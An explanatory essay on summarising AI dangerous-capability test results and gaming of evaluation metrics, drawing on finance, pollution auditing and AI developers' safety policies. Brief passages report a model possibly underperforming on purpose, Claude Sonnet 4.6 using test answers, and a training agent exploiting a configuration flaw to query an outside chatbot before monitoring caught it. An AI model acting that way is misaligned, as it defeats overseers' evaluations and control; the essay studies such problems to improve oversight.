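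An invented example shows why. Next year has a 90% chance of being good, a 5% chance of a slump and a 5% chance of a crash. For each outcome, an investor with $100 can buy contracts that pay $1 if it happens. The crash contract costs more than the slump contract, although both outcomes are equally likely, because money is worth most when nearly everyone is losing it. With no limit, the investor divides the $100 among the three contracts in proportion to the probabilities, which is the best choice under logarithmic utility, a standard model of moderate risk aversion.

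| | Price of $1 | Wealth with no limit | With a VaR limit | With a limit on expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good year | 80 cents | $112.50 | $110.84 | $108.75 |
| Slump | 8 cents | $62.50 | $80.00 | $80.00 |
| Crash | 12 cents | $41.67 | $41.05 | $55.00 |

Now suppose the investor must end the year with at least $80 with 95% probability. The investor can meet this rule while leaving one of the two bad cases uncovered, and covering the slump is cheaper than covering the crash. The investor pays for this partly by taking money from the crash contracts. The investor's 95% VaR falls from $37.50 to $20, but the loss in a crash rises from $58.33 to $58.95.

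Basak and Shapiro propose limiting expected losses instead, measured by what it would cost today to insure against all shortfalls below the floor. If this cost may not exceed $3, the investor has to cover part of the crash as well and ends up with $55 in a crash, because insuring the remaining $25 shortfall would cost 25 × 12 cents = $3. This measure is closer to the expected overshoot than to expected shortfall (ES), since it counts losses beyond a fixed level and therefore needs a cutoff.

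In many of Basak and Shapiro's calculations, losses in the worst cases were two to ten times as large with a VaR limit as with a limit on expected losses, though the two limits gave almost the same result for cautious investors over three months. Investors with a VaR limit lost only 1 to 10% more in the worst cases than investors with no limit. So a VaR limit makes the worst losses only a little larger, and its main problem is that it doesn't reduce them.

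The size of the problem also depends on how prices move. Wu and Xiao (2002), in *An analysis of risk measures*, found in simulated portfolios that VaR was as effective as tail averages at reducing risk when returns were normally distributed, but not when prices could jump. However, *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* finds that the risk of jumps can lead investors with a VaR limit to insure against more of the worst cases, which eases the problem.

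### Expected shortfall has a loophole too

A trader can lose a job and a reputation but not the billions that the bank might lose, so beyond some point larger losses leave the trader no worse off. *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) proves that in many standard market models, a limit on ES does nothing to restrain such a trader.

The trick is to sell insurance against a very rare disaster. Suppose the disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening, and buyers pay 2.5 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it does. A trader who sells a billion contracts collects $25 million and has a 0.1% chance of a net loss of $975 million. The worst 5% of outcomes consist of the disaster and another 4.9% in which the trader simply keeps the $25 million. In millions of dollars, ES at a 95% tail level is

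(0.1 × 975 − 4.9 × 25) / 5 = −5,

which counts as a gain. Selling ten times as many contracts changes this to −50, so the limit never stops the trader from selling more.

At this tail level, the trick requires a disaster contract that costs at least 20 times its expected payout. Armstrong and Brigo (2019), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, looked for such opportunities in options on the S&P 500 share index. Whether they found any depended heavily on the probability model, but ES limits failed under some plausible-looking models. If returns are normally distributed, the loophole is unrealistic. For ES over the worst 1% of outcomes, it would require a portfolio whose expected return exceeds the risk-free return by more than 2.67 standard deviations.

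Armstrong and Brigo recommend a limit that penalises large losses more than proportionally, so that a position ten times as large counts as more than ten times as bad. *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators* (2020) instead suggests applying the VaR or ES limit continuously rather than once.

ES closes one loophole in VaR. Lecture slides by Wang (2016) describe how a firm can lower its measured risk by splitting up. At the 95% level, it could create 21 subsidiaries and have each bear the firm's entire loss in a different 1/21 of cases. Each subsidiary then has only a 4.8% chance of a loss, so its VaR is zero. This doesn't work with ES because the subsidiaries' ES figures always add up to at least the ES of the whole firm.

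Capability scores usually have a maximum, so they have no counterpart to an unlimited loss. But ES can still obscure an extreme test result, as it does the disaster in the example, by averaging it with many ordinary ones.

### Pollution readings just below the limit

If people game a cutoff, many results should fall just on the right side of it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found this pattern in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid their own environmental auditors. The researchers sent independent engineers to take the same measurements at the same places, usually within a few weeks. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported a reading below the legal limit when the true reading was above it. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, presumably because such readings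 looked like ordinary compliance.

According to Duflo and colleagues' summary of the study, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%. Some audits cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that the auditors skipped some measurements.

A cluster of results just below a cutoff does not by itself prove gaming. A plant might install just enough equipment to comply, and a model's score may be close to a cutoff by chance, as with the two scores of about 21 out of 45 on Anthropic's software tasks. In Gujarat, the proof of gaming came from the second set of measurements.

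### A reason not to declare a threshold crossed

Anthropic's earlier safety policy gave the company an incentive similar to that of the plants. Karnofsky (2026), who led the work on the new version, describes this incentive in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher capability thresholds would have required security against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic could not have achieved this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it just as severely. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but says the pressure distorted its risk assessment work.

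A company may also have an innocent reason for not declaring a threshold crossed, because the evidence may be ambiguous. Anthropic's behaviour at a lower threshold supports this explanation. It applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution and, according to Karnofsky, still had no compelling evidence of high risk more than nine months later. A company intent on gaming its own rule could have waited for that evidence. But the ASL-3 safeguards were manageable, so this is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if crossing a threshold meant a long pause.

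The way evaluators check their data can also introduce bias. In the survey about Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic followed up on the five worrying answers. Each correction may have been right, but evaluators who recheck only the unwelcome answers will find only errors that overstate the risk.

The new policy weakens the incentive by dropping the commitment to pause. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which describe the current level of risk whatever it is, and Karnofsky expects honesty to be easier when a conclusion has less extreme consequences. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund (2026) agree that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that nobody will follow. But they think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A commenter on Karnofsky's post considers the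 new policy "even less safe" than the old one.

### Harder tests for stronger models

Once models pass a dangerous capability test, developers tend to move on to a harder one. In biology, for example, they have gone from factual questions to written protocols and then to laboratory trials. An outsider might suspect that the standard for "dangerous" will always be just beyond what the latest model can do.

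The innocent explanation is that most of these tests are rule-out tests. Passing one doesn't show that a model is dangerous, so evaluators need a harder test to find out whether it is.

Both explanations predict a series of ever harder tests, so we cannot tell from the series alone which is right. We can learn more from when the developer chose the new test. If the developer described the harder test, and the result that would count as dangerous, before the model passed the easier one, it could not have tailored the standard to the model. Developers can also keep reporting results on the old test, so readers can see how far scores have risen.

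### Manipulating the example

We can compare how metrics respond to gaming by returning to the two invented models with ten tasks each. Model B's scores are 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 15, 20, 20, 61 and 95. The table shows three ways its developer could make it look safer.

| Model B | Original | 61 lowered to 59 | Ten tasks with a score of 0 added | Task with a score of 95 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
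| Tasks above 60 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of tasks above 60 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Mean | 25.6 | 25.4 | 12.8 | 17.9 |
| VaR at 80% | 20 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| ES at 80% | 78 | 77 | 49 | 42.8 |
| Highest score | 95 | 95 | 95 | 61 |

Lowering one score by two points halves the number of tasks above 60 but reduces ES by only one point. To bring model B's ES down to model A's 58.5 by changing scores, the developer would have to lower the two highest by a total of 39 points. ES is therefore much harder to game this way than a count above a cutoff.

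VaR doesn't change either, but only because it ignores the two highest scores. A developer with a limit on VaR could also copy the investors in Basak and Shapiro's model. Model A's three highest scores are 55, 58 and 59. If its developer lowered the 55 to 41 and let the other two rise to 100, VaR would fall from 55 to 41, but ES would rise from 58.5 to 100.

Adding tasks is much more effective against ES. Adding ten tasks on which both models score zero expands the worst 20% from two tasks to four. Model B's ES is then the average of 95, 61, 20 and 20, which is 49. Model A's ES falls only to 53, because its third and fourth highest scores are 55 and 40. Model A now looks more dangerous than Model B.

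This can happen without any intention to mislead. Evaluators add very hard tasks to keep a test from becoming saturated, and these tasks lower ES until models can solve them. One solution is to average a fixed number of top scores instead of a fixed share. The average of the two highest scores remains 78 for model B and 58.5 for model A however many zeros we add. But this average, like the highest score, can rise but never fall as tasks are added, so it is comparable only between models that took the same tasks.

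Very easy tasks cause a different problem. If we add ten tasks on which both models score 100, ES and the highest score are 100 for both. Neither model looks safe, but a developer could use such a test to argue that its new model is no more dangerous than an older one.

An evaluator can lower every metric in the table except VaR by removing a task. The highest score is the most exposed because it depends on a single task, but ES falls further, from 78 to 42.8. The evaluator might have a good reason to remove the task, for example if the model found the answer online. Readers can judge whether the removal was justified only if they know the task existed.

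A developer can also game the comparison by choosing the metric after seeing the results. Model B has the higher ES at a tail level of 80%, but model A has the higher ES at 60%. Choosing the tail level afterwards gives a developer almost as much room to game the comparison as moving a cutoff does.

### Testing less to look safer

The expected minimum margin is especially easy to improve by testing less, because it depends on the highest score reached. In the previous section's example with four futures, a developer tests its model three times in a year, and the danger level is 60.

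| Tests included | Expected minimum margin | Chance of reaching the danger level |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 10.5 | 25% |
| First two | 16.75 | 0% |
| First only | 26.25 | 0% |

Ending the assessment period before the third test removes the one score above 60. Making fewer attempts has the same effect.

The measure therefore penalises developers who test thoroughly. Evaluators can correct for this by reporting the figure for a fixed number of attempts. For example, a developer that runs 100 attempts can use the formula for the expected best of k attempts, with k = 5, to report a margin comparable with that of a developer that ran only five.

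Weaker elicitation affects every metric. If worse prompts lower every score by 10 points, the mean, VaR, ES and highest score all fall by 10, and the margin grows by 10. The effect can be much larger. For example, a different scaffold more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's result on the low-level code task. A model may also underperform on purpose, and no summary statistic can correct for that.

### Fixing the test in advance

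A developer that publishes its list of tasks before testing cannot quietly add tasks on which the model scores zero or drop the task with the highest score. It also has to specify the metric, the tail level, any danger level and the number of attempts in advance, or it can still choose them after testing.

A fixed list has weaknesses. Models may see the tasks in training, stronger models will eventually saturate them, and a developer that knows the tasks can train a model to fail those tasks specifically. An outside body could keep some of the tasks secret. If a model scores much lower on the known tasks than on comparable secret ones, its score on the known tasks is probably misleading. When evaluators need new tasks, they can run at least one older model on both versions of the test to separate changes in the test from changes in the models.

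### Outside testers

The experiment in Gujarat is strong evidence that outside testers can help, but also that it matters who chooses and pays them. Duflo and colleagues divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the existing system. For the other, the researchers made four changes:

- they assigned auditors to plants at random;
- they paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund;
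- independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning;
- in the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

False reports of compliance fell by 80%. The plants also polluted less, and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors. Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

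Current reviews of AI developers are closer to the old system. Anthropic says it will appoint expert reviewers without major conflicts of interest and give them access to Risk Reports with few or no redactions. But the company chooses the reviewers, and according to Williams and Freund, its policy requires a review only if a model is extremely capable and the published report has significant redactions. The reviewers also examine the company's reasoning rather than measuring the model again.

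The AI equivalent of the repeated readings would be for outsiders to rerun a random fifth of the tasks. In some ways this is easier than measuring pollution, because a developer can preserve the exact model version, whereas a plant's emissions change from week to week. But results still vary between attempts, so a single different outcome proves little. Outsiders may also elicit less capability from a model than its developer can, because they have less time and know it less well. Their low score would then seem to confirm the developer's score, even if the developer's own elicitation was weak.

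### Publishing effort and individual results

Developers can state how hard they tried to draw out a model's abilities, including the number of attempts, the token budget, the tools, any further training and whether they switched off safeguards. Reporting these details doesn't prevent weak elicitation, but it makes it easier to notice and can help readers adjust the result. For example, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate on its hacking tasks, so a reader can roughly estimate what a larger budget would have achieved. Prompt quality is harder to describe, and two teams with the same budget may get quite different results.

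The best protection against someone picking a metric for its convenient result is to publish the score for every task and attempt, much as ecologists recommend for their simulations. Readers could then calculate ES at any tail level, count the tasks above any cutoff, and leave out tasks that no model can solve. In the example with ten added zeros, they would see why model B's ES had fallen.

Tasks that test dangerous capabilities may have to stay secret, because they could help an attacker or end up in training data. Developers can still publish each task's score with an ID and a rough description, such as the domain and the time a human expert needs. If they keep the same IDs for each new model, readers can see when a task has been dropped. Readers won't learn about attempts that a developer ran but never reported unless an outside tester has access to the complete logs.

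## How do continuous summaries lead to decisions?

Whatever summary evaluators report, a developer still has to decide whether to release the model, and a rule for that decision needs a cutoff. Reporting expected shortfall (ES) or a margin may therefore seem only to move the cutoff from the score to the summary.

Making a decision requires a cutoff, but the evaluation report doesn't have to include one. An evaluator can publish the whole exceedance curve, and a developer, a regulator and a customer can each apply their own rule to it. If one of them later adopts a stricter rule, nobody has to repeat the tests. If the report says only that the model is below a cutoff, readers can't tell whether it would also be below a lower one.

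### Graded responses

Many decisions about a risk are also matters of degree. Under the Basel Committee's market risk rules, a bank's capital requirement rises with its measured ES. With a multiplier of 1.5, a bank with an ES of $100 million needs about $150 million in capital, and one with an ES of $101 million needs about $151.5 million. A small error in ES therefore has a small effect. Cutoffs elsewhere in the rules have larger effects. For a bank with an ES of $100 million, a fifth exception in the yearly backtest raises the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70, which immediately adds $20 million to the requirement.

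An AI developer could similarly tie the share of sessions that people review to a model's capability score. In a hypothetical rule, the share is zero up to a score of 40, then rises linearly to 100% at 80. People would review 50% of sessions for a model that scores 60 and 52.5% for one that scores 61, so a one-point error in the score would have little effect.

In practice, responses to risk tend to increase in steps. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as its Sol model. When it concluded on August 7, 2026 that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI could act before it was certain because the response was extra monitoring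 rather than a ban.

Access can be graded too. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI offers some of its strongest cyber and life-science capabilities only to vetted defenders and researchers. Other decisions, such as whether to publish a model's weights, have no middle option, because a developer cannot expect publishing only some of the weights to reduce the danger proportionally.

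### The choices that remain

Each threshold-free metric still depends on the evaluator's choices, some of which can change which of two models looks more dangerous.

| Choice | Summaries that depend on it | Can it change the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Tail level | Value at risk (VaR), ES | Yes |
| Assessment period or number of attempts | Expected minimum margin | Yes |
| Harm weights | Any average of scores | Yes |
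| Task set | All | Yes |
| Reference danger level | Expected minimum margin, ES of the smallest margin | No, if it is fixed and the same for every model |
| Reference danger level | Chance of reaching the level, expected overshoot | Yes |

The two invented models with ten tasks each show the effect of the tail level and the task set. Model A has the higher ES at a tail level of 60% and model B at 70%, and adding ten tasks on which both score zero reverses their order at 80%. The assessment period can also change which model is closer to the danger level. One model's score might rise from 30 to 60 over a year as people find better tools, while another's stays at 45. The second model is closer if the period covers only the first test, but the first is closer if it covers the whole year.

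Harm weights express how much worse a high score is than a low one. A plain mean treats the step from 10 to 20 as equal to the step from 85 to 95. By that measure, model A is more dangerous than model B, with a mean of 34.7 against 25.6. If harm instead grows tenfold with every 20 points, we can replace each score x with 10^(x/20) and average the results, which gives about 247 for model A and 5,740 for model B. Model B now looks 23 times as dangerous as model A, almost entirely because of its score of 95.

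Sometimes these choices make no difference. If one model's exceedance curve is at least as high as the other's at every score, no tail level can reverse their order, and neither can any harm weights that rise with the score. If we sort both models' scores and pair them from lowest to highest, the first model's score is at least as high in every pair, so its average over any part of the list is also at least as high. The curves for models A and B cross because A has the higher score in the lowest eight pairs and B has the higher score in the top two. If B's two highest scores were 50 and 55, A would have the higher score in all ten. Evaluators can therefore check whether the curves cross before they argue about tail levels.

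### A cutoff that follows from costs

Where a decision does need a cutoff, a developer can derive it from the costs on each side. The simplest rule is to use a safeguard if the harm it prevents, on average, exceeds its cost:

p × e × H > C,

where p is the yearly chance of a severe attack that the model would make possible, H is the harm from such an attack, e is the share of that risk that the safeguard removes, and C is the safeguard's yearly cost. Dividing by e × H gives the cutoff for p, which is C / (e × H).

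One safeguard is monitoring. OpenAI estimates that it uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies between workloads. A developer that spends $40 million a year on running such models would therefore pay $8 million a year for monitoring. Suppose monitoring would prevent 80% of attacks and an attack would cost $10 billion. The cutoff is then an attack probability of $8 million / (0.8 × $10 billion) = 0.1% per year.

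To turn this into a capability score, the developer needs an estimate of how p rises with the score. In this invented example, p grows tenfold with every 20 points.

| Capability score | Yearly chance of an attack, p | Average harm prevented per year | Worth $8 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.01% | $0.8 million | No |
| 50 | 0.03% | $2.5 million | No |
| 60 | 0.1% | $8 million | Break-even |
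| 70 | 0.32% | $25 million | Yes |
| 80 | 1% | $80 million | Yes |

The cutoff is 60, and anyone who disagrees with it has to say which input is wrong. It falls to 40 if an attack would cost $100 billion, and rises to 66 if monitoring costs twice as much. The calculation shows what the developer assumed, but the cutoff is still imprecise because nobody knows p or H well.

Small errors also matter less with a cutoff derived this way, because the two options are equally good at the cutoff and nearly equal close to it. A developer that fails to monitor a model with a true score of 61 saves $8 million but allows about $9 million in harm that monitoring would have prevented, for a net loss of about $1 million. Large errors still matter, since the same mistake at a true score of 70 leads to a net loss of about $17 million.

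Applying the rule requires more than a single score. Suppose that a model's true score is equally likely to be 50 or 70. The average harm prevented is (2.5 + 25.3) / 2 = $13.9 million, so monitoring is clearly worthwhile, even though it would only break even at the average score of 60. This is because a score of 70 would raise the risk by more than a score of 50 would lower it. A developer that receives only the average score or a verdict cannot account for this difference.

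The cutoff also depends on whose losses are counted. The developer pays for the safeguard, while other people would suffer most of the harm, so a developer that counts only its own losses will set the cutoff too high.

### Losses that nobody can undo

The rule above compares averages, and an average treats a guaranteed loss of $100 million the same as a 1% chance of losing $10 billion. ES at a 99% tail level distinguishes them, because it is $100 million for the first and $10 billion for the second.

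The difference matters most if the loss is irreversible. Suppose each new model release brings $200 million in benefits and has an independent 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. Each release gains $100 million on average, so the rule approves all of them. Over 100 releases, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If people can repair the damage, the releases may still be worthwhile, because they bring $20 billion in benefits and the disasters cost $10 billion on average. If a disaster kills large numbers of people or prevents any later releases, the benefits of the other releases cannot make up for it.

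Irreversible losses also make waiting more valuable. Suppose a model would bring $10 million a month in benefits for a year but has a 1% chance of enabling the same disaster. Releasing it now gains 120 − 100 = $20 million on average, which is better than never releasing it. But if a three-month study could establish whether the model is dangerous, the developer could give up $30 million in benefits and then release the model only if it is safe. Waiting therefore gains 0.99 × 90, or about $89 million on average. A rule that compares only "release" and "don't release" would miss this option. The study would be worth much less if the developer could release the model, notice the first signs of trouble and withdraw it in time.

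Stopping a model quickly helps only with harm that hasn't happened yet. OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞 reports, but someone has to give the order. In September 2026, an agent in training used a configuration flaw to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. That delay is acceptable for a harmless question, but an agent could do permanent damage in that time.

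### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

One way to guard against irreversible losses is to limit their probability, whatever the benefits. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call such a limit a risk threshold. It sets the highest acceptable probability for a harm of a given severity. For example, it might require that a model not raise the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than a stated number of percentage points. A capability threshold is instead defined by what the model can do.

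Other industries already use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulation treats a plant's yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The units of a threshold matter because risk accumulates. If an AI developer accepted a 0.1% chance of disaster per release, 100 independent releases would carry a 9.5% chance of at least one disaster.

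Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle, because people care about the amount of harm. A stated limit also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable, and it lets the company use whatever safeguards work best to meet the limit. The main argument against risk thresholds is that estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. A company may also have an incentive to produce low estimates, just as it has an incentive to produce low evaluation scores, and it can sometimes lower an estimate by changing one assumption.

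Their advice is therefore to

1. define risk thresholds;
2. use them to help set capability thresholds;
3. rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

The second step requires a risk model, which describes how an ability could lead to harm. The table above is a crude risk model. With a risk threshold of 0.1% per year, it gives a capability threshold of 60. If the estimates of p could be off by a factor of about three in either direction, the capability threshold could be anywhere from 50 to 70. This is why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. They expect risk thresholds to play a more direct role if the estimates improve.

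Capability thresholds are easier to test but also have problems, including the "zone of ambiguity" that Anthropic reported. Even when the tests are accurate, a threshold can end up too high or too low, because the same ability becomes more or less dangerous as defences and attackers change.

Setting a risk threshold involves value judgements about how to weigh harms against benefits, how much safeguards may cost, and how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to make these judgements.

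### Defining "endangered"

The US agency NOAA Fisheries also had to separate estimates from value judgements. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 defines an endangered species as one "in danger of extinction", without saying how much danger or over what period. With no uniform guidelines, decisions were inconsistent. In *Recommendations to NOAA Fisheries* (DeMaster, Angliss and colleagues, 2004), a working group proposed that the agency first choose a definition and then set its "policy parameters", the values determined by public policy rather than biology.

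Under one of its three candidate definitions, a species is endangered if its probability of extinction within a set time exceeds a set percentage. Both values are policy parameters, such as 5% within 100 years. A second definition avoids the single time horizon by weighting the chance of extinction at every point in time. It resembles a threshold-free metric in this respect, but the agency would have to choose the weights and would still need a cutoff probability. The third uses the population size below which having so few animals is itself a danger, for instance because they cannot find mates. Choosing that size implicitly sets the accepted level of risk.

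For most species the agency lacks the data to estimate extinction risk, so the group suggested using simpler measures, such as population size or rate of decline. Capability thresholds are similar substitutes for a risk that nobody can measure well. To choose among the simpler measures, DeMaster and colleagues recommended performance testing, in which researchers would simulate many species with known risks and check how often each simple rule gives the same classification as the full definition. They expected this to take at least two years. In the meantime, they wanted the agency to separate risk analysis, which estimates a species' prospects, from risk management, which involves deciding how high the risk must be, how soon and with what certainty, to justify protection.

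AI evaluators could test a proposed cutoff in the same way. They could simulate models with known abilities, give them noisy tests, and count how often the cutoff triggers the safeguards that the risk threshold would require. The results would be less reliable than in biology, because a simulation of AI-enabled attacks would depend mostly on expert opinion. Separating estimates from policy is still useful, because a critic can then accept a developer's risk estimate but reject the developer's decision to take that risk.

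### Noticing too late

Even a well-chosen threshold fails if evaluators learn too late that a model has crossed it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this delay in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place all dangers on one scale and estimate how dangerous a model is by the highest level that any test detects. They assume that tests can miss an ability but never detect one that the model lacks, so the estimate is a lower bound.

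Let y be the model's true level, y* the threshold, and r(u) the sensitivity of the tests at level u. The chance that the tests reveal a crossing is

1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with u running from y* to y.

If the true level is exactly at the threshold, the integral and the chance of detection are both zero. The chance of detection rises only as the model moves further past the threshold. The table gives the results for a threshold of 60 and two invented sets of tests.

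| True level | Sensitivity 0.1 per point | Sensitivity 0.02 per point above 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0% | 0% |
| 65 | 39% | 10% |
| 70 | 63% | 18% |
| 80 | 86% | 33% |
| 90 | 95% | 45% |

If the tests have a constant sensitivity of r, the model is on average about 1/r points past the threshold when evaluators detect the crossing. For r = 0.1, that is 10 points, or two months if models gain 5 points a month. The second set of tests has few hard tasks, so evaluators probably still wouldn't have detected the crossing when the model reaches 90.

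A developer that wants a warning in time has to set its trigger below the threshold, and the formula shows how far below. With a sensitivity of 0.1 and a threshold of 60, a trigger at 45 gives a 78% chance of a warning by the time the true level reaches the threshold. For a 95% chance, the trigger has to be ln(20) / 0.1 ≈ 30 points below the threshold, at 30. A developer can therefore calculate its safety margin from the quality of its tests and the chance of a miss that it accepts, and better tests allow a smaller margin.

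Bova and colleagues advise evaluators to divide their effort between tests near the current estimated frontier and tests for more severe dangers. The frontier tests track steady progress, and the tests for more severe dangers limit how late evaluators discover that a threshold has been crossed if progress is faster than expected. Bova and colleagues also warn that competition can keep developers from building good tests or acting on the results.

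Real tests can also overstate a model's capability, as when Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the test answers. A trigger far below the threshold will then produce more false alarms. Evaluators also rarely know how sensitive their tests are, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to measure. The formula is more useful for comparing testing plans than for setting an exact margin.

### What developers now commit to report

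Developers' current policies combine graded responses, cutoffs and written judgement. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, the report has to analyse the risk that remains after safeguards and discuss whether a model has crossed the relevant capability threshold. It also has to assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. This resembles the cost rule above, but Anthropic doesn't have to quantify the risks or the benefits.

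The policy does not set a scale for these ratings. In the case that METR reviewed, the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was rated in words, as very low. Readers cannot tell whether that means one in a thousand or one in a million, and they cannot reliably compare it with the rating in the next report.

Anthropic's policy requires neither a tail average nor a numerical margin, though earlier versions came closer to doing so. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer and instead required an argument that models were "sufficiently far" from the capability thresholds, with informal estimates of how further scaling would change the results. The current contents list for Risk Reports includes whether a model has crossed a threshold but has no separate entry for how far away it is.

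OpenAI's main policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, has graded levels. The company doesn't deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards during development as well. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

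In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, and more on the model's own alignment as access widens. Before each new stage, a safety review covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may pause training or hold back the release. This splits one yes-or-no decision into several, and a mistake at an early stage exposes fewer people to risk.

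OpenAI wrote a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It sorts capabilities into three tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it may address better by monitoring models after release. OpenAI also considers the scale and probability of harm that remain after safeguards, and promises "appropriate safety margins" but gives no size for them. As an example, it says it has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. This partly corrects for late detection, but only if the tests are good enough to raise the doubt. The tiers and risk criteria include no tail average, so OpenAI evidently believes that a developer can satisfy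 the EU Code without one and without quantifying its safety margins.

In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers described the company's approach, which also ties capability thresholds to measurable scores. The company could use such a score to report how far a model is from a threshold, but a rule-out test requires knowing only whether the score is above or below it.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also moving from fixed test results towards written arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and treats the evidence-based "safety cases" used in aviation and nuclear power as a distant goal. Anthropic likewise recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that the risk is low, but concedes that they may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment. A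 written argument can include a whole exceedance curve, its uncertainty and the cost of each safeguard. But somebody still has to judge whether the argument is strong enough, and outsiders will find it harder to notice a change in that standard than a change in a published number.
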